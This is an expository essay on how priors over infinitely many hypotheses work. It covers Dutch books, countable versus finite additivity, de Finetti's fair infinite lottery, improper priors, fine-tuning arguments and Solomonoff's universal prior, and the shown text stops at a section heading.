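# Priors over unlimited possibilities and their effects on what agents do

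## What is a prior, and in what ways can possibilities be unlimited?

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence in question. The idea comes from Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how those degrees should fit together and change with evidence. Statisticians use priors to estimate quantities from data, and theorists of artificial intelligence build them into models of ideal agents. In most textbook cases there are only a few possibilities, such as the six faces of a die. A reasoner who wants to consider every way the world might be has a harder task, because the list has no obvious end. She has to decide how to divide her belief among these possibilities, and then how to act on the result.

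### Degrees of belief

One old way to put a number on a belief is to look at how a person would bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) presents an analysis by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which a person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The analysis has flaws, such as that someone who hates gambling may turn down every bet, however confident she is. But it shows why degrees of belief ought to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a person believes a claim to degree 0.75 and its denial to degree 0.30. She should then be willing to pay 0.75 for a bet on the claim and 0.30 for a bet on the denial, a total of 1.05. Exactly one of the bets pays 1, so she loses 0.05 whatever happens.

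Philosophers call such a package a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes Dutch book arguments as perhaps the most influential kind of argument for three basic rules: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive claims is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

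### A machine with an unknown setting

Suppose a machine has a dial that can be set to any whole number from 1 up, with no highest setting. A reasoner who cannot see the dial gives setting n a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so setting 1 gets 1/2, setting 2 gets 1/4, and setting 3 gets 1/8. Each probability is half of what remains after the earlier ones, so together they sum to exactly 1, and every setting has a probability above zero.

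Now she learns only that n is even. The standard Bayesian response is conditioning. She first lowers the probability of every odd setting to zero. The probabilities of the even settings add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, so she then multiplies each of them by 3 to bring the total back to 1.

| Setting | Prior | After learning that n is even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 |
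| 4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 3/64 |

The evidence fits settings 2 and 4 equally well, so setting 2 is still four times as probable as setting 4.

Bayes' rule puts the same procedure in one line, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the probability of H given E. On the right, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, P(H) is the prior, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses. For setting 2, this gives 1 × 1/4 ÷ 1/3 = 3/4.

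The rule also handles uncertain evidence. Suppose she has only a sensor that correctly reports odd or even nine times in ten, and it reads "even". The probability of that reading was 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 11/30, so the probability of setting 2 rises to (0.9 × 1/4) ÷ (11/30), or about 0.61. The odd settings together keep a probability of about 0.18.

The rules did not require her to start from 2⁻ⁿ. A second reasoner could start from 2 × 3⁻ⁿ, which also sums to 1 and gives setting 2 a prior of 2/9. On learning that n is even, he would raise the probability of setting 2 to 8/9, while she raised it to 3/4, and neither would have misapplied the rules. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias. They usually take this to mean spreading probability evenly unless there is reason to favor something, though it is far from obvious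 what an even spread over infinitely many settings would be.

To get 1/3, the reasoner in the example added up infinitely many probabilities. This step relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that some event on an infinite list of exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. ("Countable" means that one can number the items 1, 2, 3 and so on.) Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, adopted the rule but commented that the restriction was arbitrary. De Finetti rejected it and kept only the version for finite lists. A Dutch book argument for countable additivity exists, but it makes the demanding assumption that a bettor can take on infinitely many bets.

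The dispute makes no difference for this machine. The finite rule alone gives the even settings a weight of at least 1/4 + 1/16, at least 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, and so on. These sums approach 1/3, so the even settings have at least 1/3. The same reasoning gives the odd settings at least 2/3. The two weights must sum to 1, so the even settings have exactly 1/3. The finite and countable rules give different results only when the weights on the single possibilities add up to less than 1.

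### From belief to action

Probabilities alone recommend nothing. Decision theory adds utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and it ranks acts by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o), summing over the outcomes o

A bet that pays 1 unit of utility if n = 2 is worth 1/4 to the reasoner before she learns that n is even, so buying it at 0.5 would mean an expected loss of 0.25. Once she knows that n is even, the bet is worth 3/4 to her, and buying it at the same price brings an expected gain of 0.25.

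Utility is different from money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 20,000 ducats, for which a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats and a pauper cannot. Utilities are usually measured using lotteries too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. In its example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility for her is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

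Only the zero point and the size of the unit on a utility scale are arbitrary, so the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and a walker assigns utility 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

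### Hypotheses as programs

To cover whole worlds, theorists need a common format for hypotheses, and computer programs provide one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that, for Bayesian purposes, a complete hypothesis amounts to a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation based on the earlier ones. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever came before, and the hypothesis that a deck is in a known order gives probability 1 to the next card in that order.

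A program can carry out such a rule. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of instructions, and a universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. The rule can also involve chance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that a program can use the rest of the tape, filled with coin flips, as a source of randomness. Since every program is a finite string of symbols, one can list them all, shortest first and in alphabetical order within each length. Programs can therefore be numbered like the dial settings, and "the dial stands at n" becomes "program number n generates everything I will observe".

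### Three ways to have no limit

There are infinitely many hypotheses about the dial, because it may be set to any whole number. The settings above 100 have a total prior of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but a reasoner who treats that as zero can never learn that the dial is above 100, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. If the dial is at 102, even a photograph of it will leave her probability for 102 at zero, and she will have to conclude that something is wrong with the camera.

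A prior can give a hypothesis probability zero by accident. Rathmanner and Hutter describe someone who spreads belief uniformly over the proportion of ravens that are black, from 0 to 1. Every exact proportion then has probability zero, including 1. Even after seeing a million black ravens and no others, she is still certain that not all ravens are black. If she had put half her prior on "all ravens are black" and spread the rest uniformly, a hundred black ravens would have raised her belief in it to about 99%.

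The requirement that every possibility get a probability above zero is called regularity, and it has opponents. A person who gives an absurd claim zero probability violates regularity, while a person who gives the same claim 0.999 does not, which seems a strange way to judge who is being reasonable. Regularity also can't be satisfied in the raven case, because there are too many proportions between 0 and 1 to put in a numbered list, and no assignment of real numbers can give each of them positive probability and still sum to 1. Possibilities that can be numbered don't have this problem, since the nth can be given probability 2⁻ⁿ. Conditioning also produces zeros. Once the reasoner treats "n is even" as certain, the odd settings have probability zero and further conditioning can't raise it, whereas with the unreliable sensor later evidence could still make them probable again.

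Payoffs can also be unlimited. If saving one more life always adds as much value as saving the one before, then no outcome is the best possible. A utility function is unbounded if it has no upper limit or no lower limit, even though each outcome has a finite value. Infinitely many hypotheses do not make utility unbounded without something further, such as payoffs that grow with the setting. The bet on n = 2, for example, pays 0 or 1 however many settings the dial has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

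A reasoner could impose a ceiling in two ways. She could again assign a prior of zero, this time to all payoffs above some size, but then no evidence of a larger payoff could ever persuade her. Or she could judge that beyond some number, further lives add almost no value, which anyone who thinks each life counts the same will reject.

The remaining kind of unlimitedness lies inside a single world. If space is infinite and has inhabited planets throughout, then infinitely many people exist, and one hypothesis describes them all. Here too, anyone who started by giving infinite space a probability of zero would keep believing in a finite universe whatever telescopes showed. But unlike reading the dial, which leaves only one hypothesis, becoming certain that space is infinite does not remove the infinity. The reasoner still has infinitely many people to consider, even if each of their lives is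 modest and no payoff to any one of them is large.

### When the true world is not on the list

All this assumes that the true world is in the hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses to which the reasoner gives positive weight. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this assumption "realizability", and game theorists say that a prior that satisfies it contains a grain of truth. The true world is outside the class when none of the hypotheses matches the process that produces the reasoner's observations. Leaving a hypothesis out has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero.

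Suppose somebody turns the dial every night. Then no hypothesis of the form "the setting is n" is true. Because her sensor is unreliable, the reasoner can still condition on its readings every day, and her probabilities will still sum to 1, so she can't tell from the arithmetic that anything is wrong.

A reasoner may never settle on a hypothesis if the true one is outside its class. Suppose the class holds two hypotheses with equal priors, that a coin lands heads a quarter of the time and that it lands heads three quarters of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favor of three quarters, and each tail divides them by three, so a lead of four heads makes the odds 81 to 1. As the tosses continue, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, and the reasoner grows nearly certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation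 among the possible failures, along with badly calibrated probabilities, bad estimates of averages and mistakes about what causes what.

Even if no hypothesis on the list is true, there is still a limit on how much worse the reasoner can predict than any one of them. The probability she gives to any run of data is at least her prior weight on a hypothesis times the probability that hypothesis gives to the same data. A predictor's surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If hypothesis n has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, her total surprise is never more than n bits above that of hypothesis n, however long the run. If every hypothesis on the list predicts badly, she may too.

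Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that if the class contains the truth, Bayesian predictions converge to the true probabilities, even in a world whose future does not resemble its past. They also call this condition hard to meet for any rich class. One reason, according to Demski and Garrabrant, is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a complete and detailed model of it. Such an agent might still know the true laws of physics, but it may be unable to calculate the probabilities that follow from them, which a Bayesian also needs.

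If two agents try to predict each other by each running a full simulation of the other, neither computation ever finishes. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class of strategies that avoids this problem, but agents using them need unlimited computing power.

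## Can probability be spread evenly over infinitely many possibilities?

The prior 2⁻ⁿ makes setting 1 of the dial about a thousand times as probable as setting 11, though nothing the reasoner knows about the machine favors low settings. An even spread would treat all the settings alike, but no such spread exists if the rules of probability include countable additivity.

Suppose every setting of the dial has the same probability p. The dial must be at some setting, so the total probability must be 1. If p is positive, some whole number N is greater than 1/p, and the first N settings together have probability N × p, which is more than 1. If p is zero, countable additivity makes the total 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0. Ruling out a positive p requires only finite additivity, so anyone who wants an even spread in ordinary numbers must set p to zero and give up countable additivity.

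### De Finetti's lottery

De Finetti argued against countable additivity using a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. In Howson's (2024) reconstruction of the argument, in *Beyond finite additivity*, everyone accepts an even spread over a finite list and over an interval such as 0 to 1, so it would be odd to forbid one over the whole numbers. Countable additivity also forces a bias on the reasoner, because some finite batch of tickets must receive nearly all the probability. With the weights 2⁻ⁿ, for example, the first ten tickets have 99.9% of it. De Finetti thought it strange that "a formal axiom, instead of being neutral", should dictate this before anyone has looked at the lottery.

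One objection is that no physical device could run a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, since any real process would favor the low numbers. In *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, Bartha (2004) replies with an example of two coins that look the same. One lands heads 90% of the time, and the other lands tails 90% of the time. Someone who picks one of them at random should give heads a probability of 0.5, even though she knows the coin is biased. Similarly, she could know that the lottery favors some tickets and still have no idea which.

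The bias also affects what a reasoner can learn. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to "this machine will never fail" and divides the other half among "it first fails on run 1", "on run 2" and so on. If she divides it in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ, ten runs without a failure raise her belief that the machine will never fail to 99.9%. If she divides it evenly, each run has probability zero of being the first failure, and even a million good runs leave her at 1/2. Bartha reports that the philosopher Kevin Kelly objects to countable additivity because, as in the first case, it commits her in advance to expecting that any failure will come within some finite stretch of runs. But the even spread prevents her from learning from success, which seems worse.

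### Two tickets

Ann and Ben each draw a ticket from the same fair lottery over the whole numbers, so their numbers differ. Whoever holds the higher number at the end wins $10. Each looks only at their own ticket. They may then exchange tickets if both agree and each pays $1.

Ann has number 5,000,000. Only 4,999,999 tickets are lower, and each has probability zero, so by the finite rule the probability that Ben holds one of them is zero. Ann is certain that Ben's number is higher, so she pays to swap. Ben has number 80 billion, and by the same reasoning he is certain that Ann's is higher, so he pays too. Ann has no reason to reconsider when he agrees, because he would have agreed whatever number he drew. There is still only one prize after the swap, so together they have spent $2 and gained nothing.

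The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) describes a longer version, in which someone shuffles a hundred tickets from such a lottery and hands them to a recipient one at a time. After seeing each ticket, she is nearly certain that the next number will be higher, even though she knows that a hundred shuffled numbers hardly ever come out in ascending order. *Independence conglomerability* (Pruss 2024) describes a game in which a player names a number and wins if it is at least as high as one drawn in a fair infinite lottery. Any number she names has practically no chance of winning. If she lets a second fair lottery choose for her, she wins at least half the time, by symmetry, but once she sees which number it chose, she will think she has practically no chance.

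This failure is called non-conglomerability. Take a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, such as all the numbers Ann might hold. A probability function is conglomerable over that list if the probability of any claim lies within the range of its probabilities given each item. Before looking, Ann gives "Ben's number is higher" a probability of 1/2, but given any number she might see, she gives it 1. Howson cites a 1984 theorem by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that, under quite general conditions, every probability function that is finitely but not countably additive fails in this way over some countable list. Countably additive functions never fail over countable lists, although they can fail over uncountable ones.

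A defender might object that Ann conditions on an event of probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. An example by the mathematician Lester Dubins, which is central to Howson's case, avoids this problem. A coin toss decides between a fair infinite lottery and an uneven one in which ticket n has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and someone then announces the winning number. Each number n has a positive probability of being announced, ½ × 0 + ½ × 2⁻ⁿ, and by Bayes' rule, whichever number is announced, the lottery was certainly the uneven one. So the reasoner knows before the announcement that she will become certain the lottery was uneven, yet she gives this a probability of only ½.

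De Finetti replied that such results are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He proposed a rule in which the agent chooses a cut-off, bets on the uneven lottery if the number is at or below it, and bets on the fair one otherwise. With an even bet of $1 and a cut-off of 10, the expected gain before the toss is about $0.999. An agent that conditions on the number and then bets on its new beliefs always backs the uneven lottery, so it wins half the time and its expected gain before the toss is zero. The rule is good advice, but an agent can follow it only by ignoring what it will believe when it bets. Raising the cut-off always improves the expected gain a little, so no cut-off is best.

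### Can a bookmaker exploit the even spread?

Someone who gives every ticket probability zero should think it fair to promise, for free, to pay $1 if ticket 1 wins. If she makes the same promise for every ticket, she is certain to lose $1. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* develops a version, due to Brian Skyrms, that works even if she refuses to make promises for free. She gets 1/3 of a dollar for the promise on ticket 1, 1/9 for ticket 2, 1/27 for ticket 3 and so on. Every deal looks strictly favorable to her, but she collects 50 cents in all and pays out $1.

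This version also gives a reason to stop at countable lists, which makes Kolmogorov's restriction less arbitrary than he thought. With uncountably many tickets, the small payments would add up to an infinite sum, and the trap would fail.

The finitist replies that infinitely many bets can each be good but bad when taken together. De Finetti therefore called beliefs coherent if no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne support him in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) with a story that involves no probabilities. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Each piece makes her better off whatever else she takes, yet taking every piece is a disaster. If good deals can combine badly even when nothing is uncertain, a sure loss from infinitely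 many bets does not prove that the beliefs behind them are irrational.

That deals with the infinite package, but a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss with just two trades. Suppose Ann gives "the winning ticket is odd" a probability of 1/2, and buys for $0.45 a bet that pays $1 if it is. The bookmaker then tells her which of these groups contains the winner: {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. Since she thinks the three tickets in the group are equally likely, her probability for "odd" falls to 1/3, and she gladly sells the bet back for $0.40. She loses five cents whichever group the bookmaker names.

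Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a two-round game of this kind and accept the result. They think an agent who can bind herself in advance should commit to refusing the second trade, and that one who cannot will lose money without being irrational. They concede that a person's present belief may then differ from the belief she expects to have later, even if she will learn only by conditioning. She could even pick her future belief by choosing which question to ask. If she divided the numbers into groups of five with one odd number in each, and asked which group contained the chosen number, she would end up with a probability of 1/5 that it is odd.

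Howson rejects the fair lottery for a different reason. For each ticket, the claim that it does not win has probability 1, but together these claims entail that no ticket wins, which is false. He argues that whatever follows from a countable list of certainties should be certain, a rule weaker than countable additivity but strong enough to exclude the lottery. A finitist will say that this assumes what is in dispute. The two trades are harder to dismiss, because Ann loses in a finite number of steps and foresees the loss.

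### Improper priors in statistics

Statisticians often use a flat prior over an unlimited range. Unlike de Finetti, they give equal positive weight to equal intervals and accept that the total is infinite. Such a prior is called improper because its weights can't be rescaled to sum to one. Statisticians then apply Bayes' rule as if the weights were probabilities. If the data make the total finite, the posterior (the updated distribution) is an ordinary probability distribution.

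Ambrogioni (2023), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, gives the standard example. A reasoner wants to estimate a mean and makes one observation y, whose error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Her prior for the mean is also normal, with center 0 and standard deviation ν. Her posterior is then normal with

center = y / (1 + σ²/ν²) and variance = 1 / (1/ν² + 1/σ²).

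If y is 10 and σ is 1, a prior with ν = 1 lowers the estimate to 5, one with ν = 10 gives about 9.90, and one with ν = 100 gives about 9.999. As ν grows without limit, the prior flattens and the posterior approaches a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ², which is the posterior the flat prior gives directly.

This works because a single observation makes distant values so improbable that the total weight becomes finite. But if the reasoner gives every dial setting weight 1 and learns only that the setting is even, infinitely many equal weights remain and she has no posterior. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) gives an example in which no amount of data produces a posterior. The prior weight grows as exp(θ²), and the observations follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. Each observation reduces the weight of distant values only by a power of θ, and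 exp(θ²) grows faster than any power of θ, so the total stays infinite.

Many statisticians justify a flat prior as the limit of ever wider proper ones. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) cautions that no standard form of convergence makes this true independently of the statistical model. The limit also gives poor guidance before any data arrive. As a normal prior on an unknown mean widens, the probability that the mean lies within a million of zero falls toward zero, as does that of every other bounded range. An agent that had to bet then would therefore bet against every bounded range.

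An improper prior can lead to contradictory answers even when the posterior is proper. Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published an example in 1972, and with James Zidek they extended it to a family of "marginalization paradoxes" in 1973. Two waiting times, X and Y, follow exponential distributions with rates θφ and φ. The distribution of their ratio, Z = Y/X, depends on θ but not on φ. Suppose θ is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, and Z turns out to be 1.

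A statistician who learns only the ratio uses its probability density, θ/(θ + z)². With z = 1, this is 1/4 for θ = 1 and 3/16 for θ = 3, so the odds in favor of 1 are 4 to 3. A colleague sees both waiting times, puts a flat prior on φ and averages over φ. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) shows that the result is proportional to θ/(θ + z)³. This also depends on the data only through the ratio, but it gives 1/8 and 3/64, or odds of 8 to 3. The first statistician therefore gives θ = 1 a probability of 57%, while knowing that she would raise it to 73% if she saw the waiting times, whatever they were.

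This could not happen with a proper prior, because her belief given the ratio would be an average of her possible beliefs given the full data. The improper prior puts infinite total weight on every range of values of Z, so that average is undefined. A prior weight of 1/φ happens to make the two answers agree in this example. In practice, a proper posterior does not guarantee that every intermediate step was legitimate.

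### Is a life-permitting universe improbable?

Philosophers have debated the same difficulty in arguments about fine-tuning. Life seems possible only if some constants of physics fall within narrow ranges, and proponents of these arguments infer that a life-permitting universe would be very unlikely to arise by chance. They usually conclude that there is a designer or that there are many universes. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, object that inferring a low probability from a narrow range requires a probability distribution. If a constant could have had any positive value, a flat weighting has an infinite total, so it is not a probability distribution.

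Taking limits doesn't help, because every bounded range then has probability zero. The narrowness of the range, which made the fine-tuning argument impressive, would no longer matter: a constant that had to lie between 1.000 and 1.001 would be no more surprising than one that had to lie between 0.001 and 10 million. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, also deny that fine-tuning shows the universe to be improbable.

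One can accept the comparison, adopt finite additivity and say that any bounded life-permitting range calls for explanation, but this raises the same problems as de Finetti's lottery. Pruss (2020), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, instead proposes an ordinary, uneven probability distribution. *Fine tuning in the context of Bayesian theory testing* argues that the difficulty affects the testing of any theory with free parameters, so a physicist who considers it decisive here would also have to give up much of ordinary physics.

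That last reply shows that physicists need proper priors, but not which ones, and the size of the improbability depends on the choice. A life-permitting range of width 0.001 has probability 1 in 10,000 if the constant is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and 1 in a billion if it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to a million. So the objection defeats an argument that relies only on the narrowness of the life-permitting range, but an argument that also defends a particular prior can survive it. Appealing to many universes raises the further problem of how to divide probability among infinitely many observers.

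### What each choice makes an agent do

*Dominance and infinite lotteries* (Pruss 2022) describes a wager that pays 1/n units of utility if ticket n wins, so it always pays something. For any positive amount, an agent with de Finetti's finitely additive beliefs is certain that the payoff will be smaller. It therefore values the wager at zero and is indifferent between taking it and getting nothing. It also still pays to exchange tickets with Ben. Its beliefs are hard to write down, too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proving such a probability function exists for all sets of whole numbers requires the Axiom of Choice, and that the function may need a separate value for each of uncountably many events. Bartha instead gives single tickets no probabilities, only ratios. His agent would trade a bet on ticket 5 for the same bet on ticket 9, but could not name a price for either.

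Infinitesimals are positive quantities smaller than every ordinary positive number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes how Wenmackers and Horsten use them to give every ticket the same positive chance, with a different rule for infinite sums. An agent with such beliefs can prefer the wager to nothing but will not pay a cent for it. In the ticket game, the agent becomes nearly certain instead of certain and still pays the dollar. Easwaran, adapting an argument by Pruss, adds that every ticket would be more likely to win in the uneven lottery than in this one. Every ticket holder would therefore want to switch, even though each lottery has exactly one winner.

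Another approach is to start with finitely many tickets and let the number grow. The wager is worth about 0.29 with ten tickets and about 0.007 with a thousand, and its value approaches zero as the number increases. The ticket game causes no problem with any finite number of tickets. With a thousand, for example, the holder of number 900 would refuse to exchange. The problem arises when Ann's number is fixed before the lottery grows. *Trust in Bayes*, a LessWrong post, treats such contradictions as evidence that infinities should be built only as limits.

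But some limits do not exist. The share of even numbers among the first N approaches 1/2, while the share of numbers with an odd number of digits keeps swinging between about 10% and 90%, so the agent would have no probability for that event. The limit can also depend on the order in which the numbers are listed. If two odd numbers come before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, the share of even numbers approaches 1/3.

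With the uneven weights 2⁻ⁿ, the wager is worth about 0.69, and the agent will pay any price below that. In the ticket game, only the holder of ticket 1 pays to exchange, because anyone with ticket 2 or higher gives the other number at most a 1/3 chance of being higher. Ann and Ben can't both hold ticket 1, so they never both pay. The agent can learn from a run of successes, and no bookmaker can use the trades described above to guarantee it a loss. But it has to favor some possibilities before it has any evidence, so it needs some way to choose which ones. For hypotheses written as programs, the best-known proposal is to give shorter programs more weight.

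## How does the universal prior weigh every computable world?

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed the universal prior in 1964. It covers every hypothesis that a computer can carry out, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, but one takes 100 bits to write and the other takes 120, the shorter one is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable. Evidence can overcome such odds fairly quickly. If the longer program correctly predicts the next 20 binary symbols with certainty, while the shorter one gives each of them a probability of 1/2, the two hypotheses become equally probable.

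### Why the weights have a finite total

The universal prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and requires that no program be the beginning of another. Without this requirement, all 2ⁿ strings of n bits could be programs. The programs of each length would then have a total weight of 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite, as with an improper prior. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet the requirement, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 sum to 1.

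The total can never exceed 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. If we fill the machine's input tape by tossing a fair coin, the probability that the tape begins with a particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). Since no program is the beginning of another, the tape can begin with at most one program, so these probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

The coin tosses also provide a second way to define the prior. Feed random bits to a universal machine, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x:

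M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here p runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely extend a shorter one. The other definition is a mixture, a weighted average over hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) × νᵢ(x)

In this formula, νᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to x, and w(i) is the hypothesis's weight. The two definitions agree because a universal machine can read the start of its tape as the code for a hypothesis and use the rest as that hypothesis's coin flips. The probability that the tape begins with the code for hypothesis i is then w(i). Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that the two constructions produce the same set of priors.

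### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

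No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but it can't always establish that the latest is the shortest. However long the search lasts, some shorter programs will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. "All ravens are black" then starts with a positive probability, so black ravens can confirm it. The prior also depends less on how a statistician labels the possibilities. A uniform prior over a proportion is not uniform over its square root, but a simple relabeling like this changes the universal prior by at most a constant factor. The universal prior also doesn't depend on whether a theory was invented before or after the data were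 seen. This helps with cases like Einstein's explanation of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, where it is otherwise unclear what prior the theory should have because astronomers already knew of the anomaly. A theory that merely copies the known data is about as long as the data, so it gets very little weight.

### The main guarantee

The limit on a reasoner's total surprise, or log loss, follows from the mixture formula in one step. Since ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term w(i) × νᵢ(x), taking logarithms to base 2 gives

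loss of ξ − loss of νᵢ ≤ −log₂ w(i).

For a 100-bit hypothesis, the right side is 100, so a reasoner who uses the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that hypothesis over all time. Over a million symbols, the extra loss averages at most 0.0001 bits per symbol. If the hypothesis predicts every symbol correctly and with certainty, she gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, because each such occasion adds at least one bit to her loss.

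A similar result holds for decisions when the hypothesis is true. Hutter considers an agent that can lose between 0 and 1 unit at each step. If an agent that knew the true 100-bit hypothesis would expect to lose 10,000 units over some long run, an agent that uses the mixture expects to lose at most about 12,500. If the informed agent expects to lose a million, the mixture agent expects to lose at most about 1,024,000, so the difference shrinks as a proportion of the total loss. But the result depends on the limit of one unit per step, and a world with unlimited payoffs has no such limit.

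No computable prior can do much better than the universal prior. If a short program computes a prior's weights, the universal prior gives each hypothesis nearly as much weight as that prior does, up to a factor that depends on the program's length.

### When the losses come

The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose a sequence is 1 every day until day 2²⁰, almost 2,900 years after the start, and 0 every day from then on. Until the change, the reasoner predicts as well as she would if the 1s never ended. Most of her loss comes on the day of the change, and her earlier record gives no sign of it.

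Hutter shows that after an unbroken run of 1s, the probability of a 0 on day n is about 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. The number 2²⁰ has a short formula, while most numbers of that size do not. If 2²⁰ has a complexity of 10 bits and an ordinary number nearby has 25, the reasoner considers a 0 about 33,000 times as likely on day 2²⁰ as on the ordinary day. Hutter admits this looks odd, but notes that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The bound on total error also limits how strongly and how often the reasoner can expect a 0 that doesn't come.

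Sometimes nearly all the loss comes at the start. Suppose every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total loss is about a million bits, but the reasoner incurs almost all of that loss on the first picture and makes few errors afterward. Hutter gives a bound on the remaining loss, which depends on how many bits it would take to describe the true hypothesis to someone who already has the data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) refines this bound. The reasoner can't use either bound to calculate how much loss remains, because she would need to know the true hypothesis.

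### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. The same argument shows that no computer can run the mixture. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it. The next symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives the actual symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the program that generates it could predict it perfectly.

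Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, gives the probability that the next symbol is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2). A sequence can defeat this rule if its next symbol is 0 whenever that probability is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Before any data the probability is 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the second symbol is 1, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing in this way produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Laplace's rule never picks up this simple pattern because it only counts symbols and ignores their order.

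Adding "the symbols alternate" to the predictor's hypotheses leaves the predictor computable, so the same procedure generates a new sequence that the improved predictor fails to learn. By the log-loss bound, the mixture over all computable hypotheses learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

Predictors that are easier to build also cannot learn every computable sequence up to a complexity much greater than their own. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that for every n there are computable sequences, with a complexity only slightly above n bits, that no predictor much simpler than n bits can learn.

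### The retreat to semimeasures

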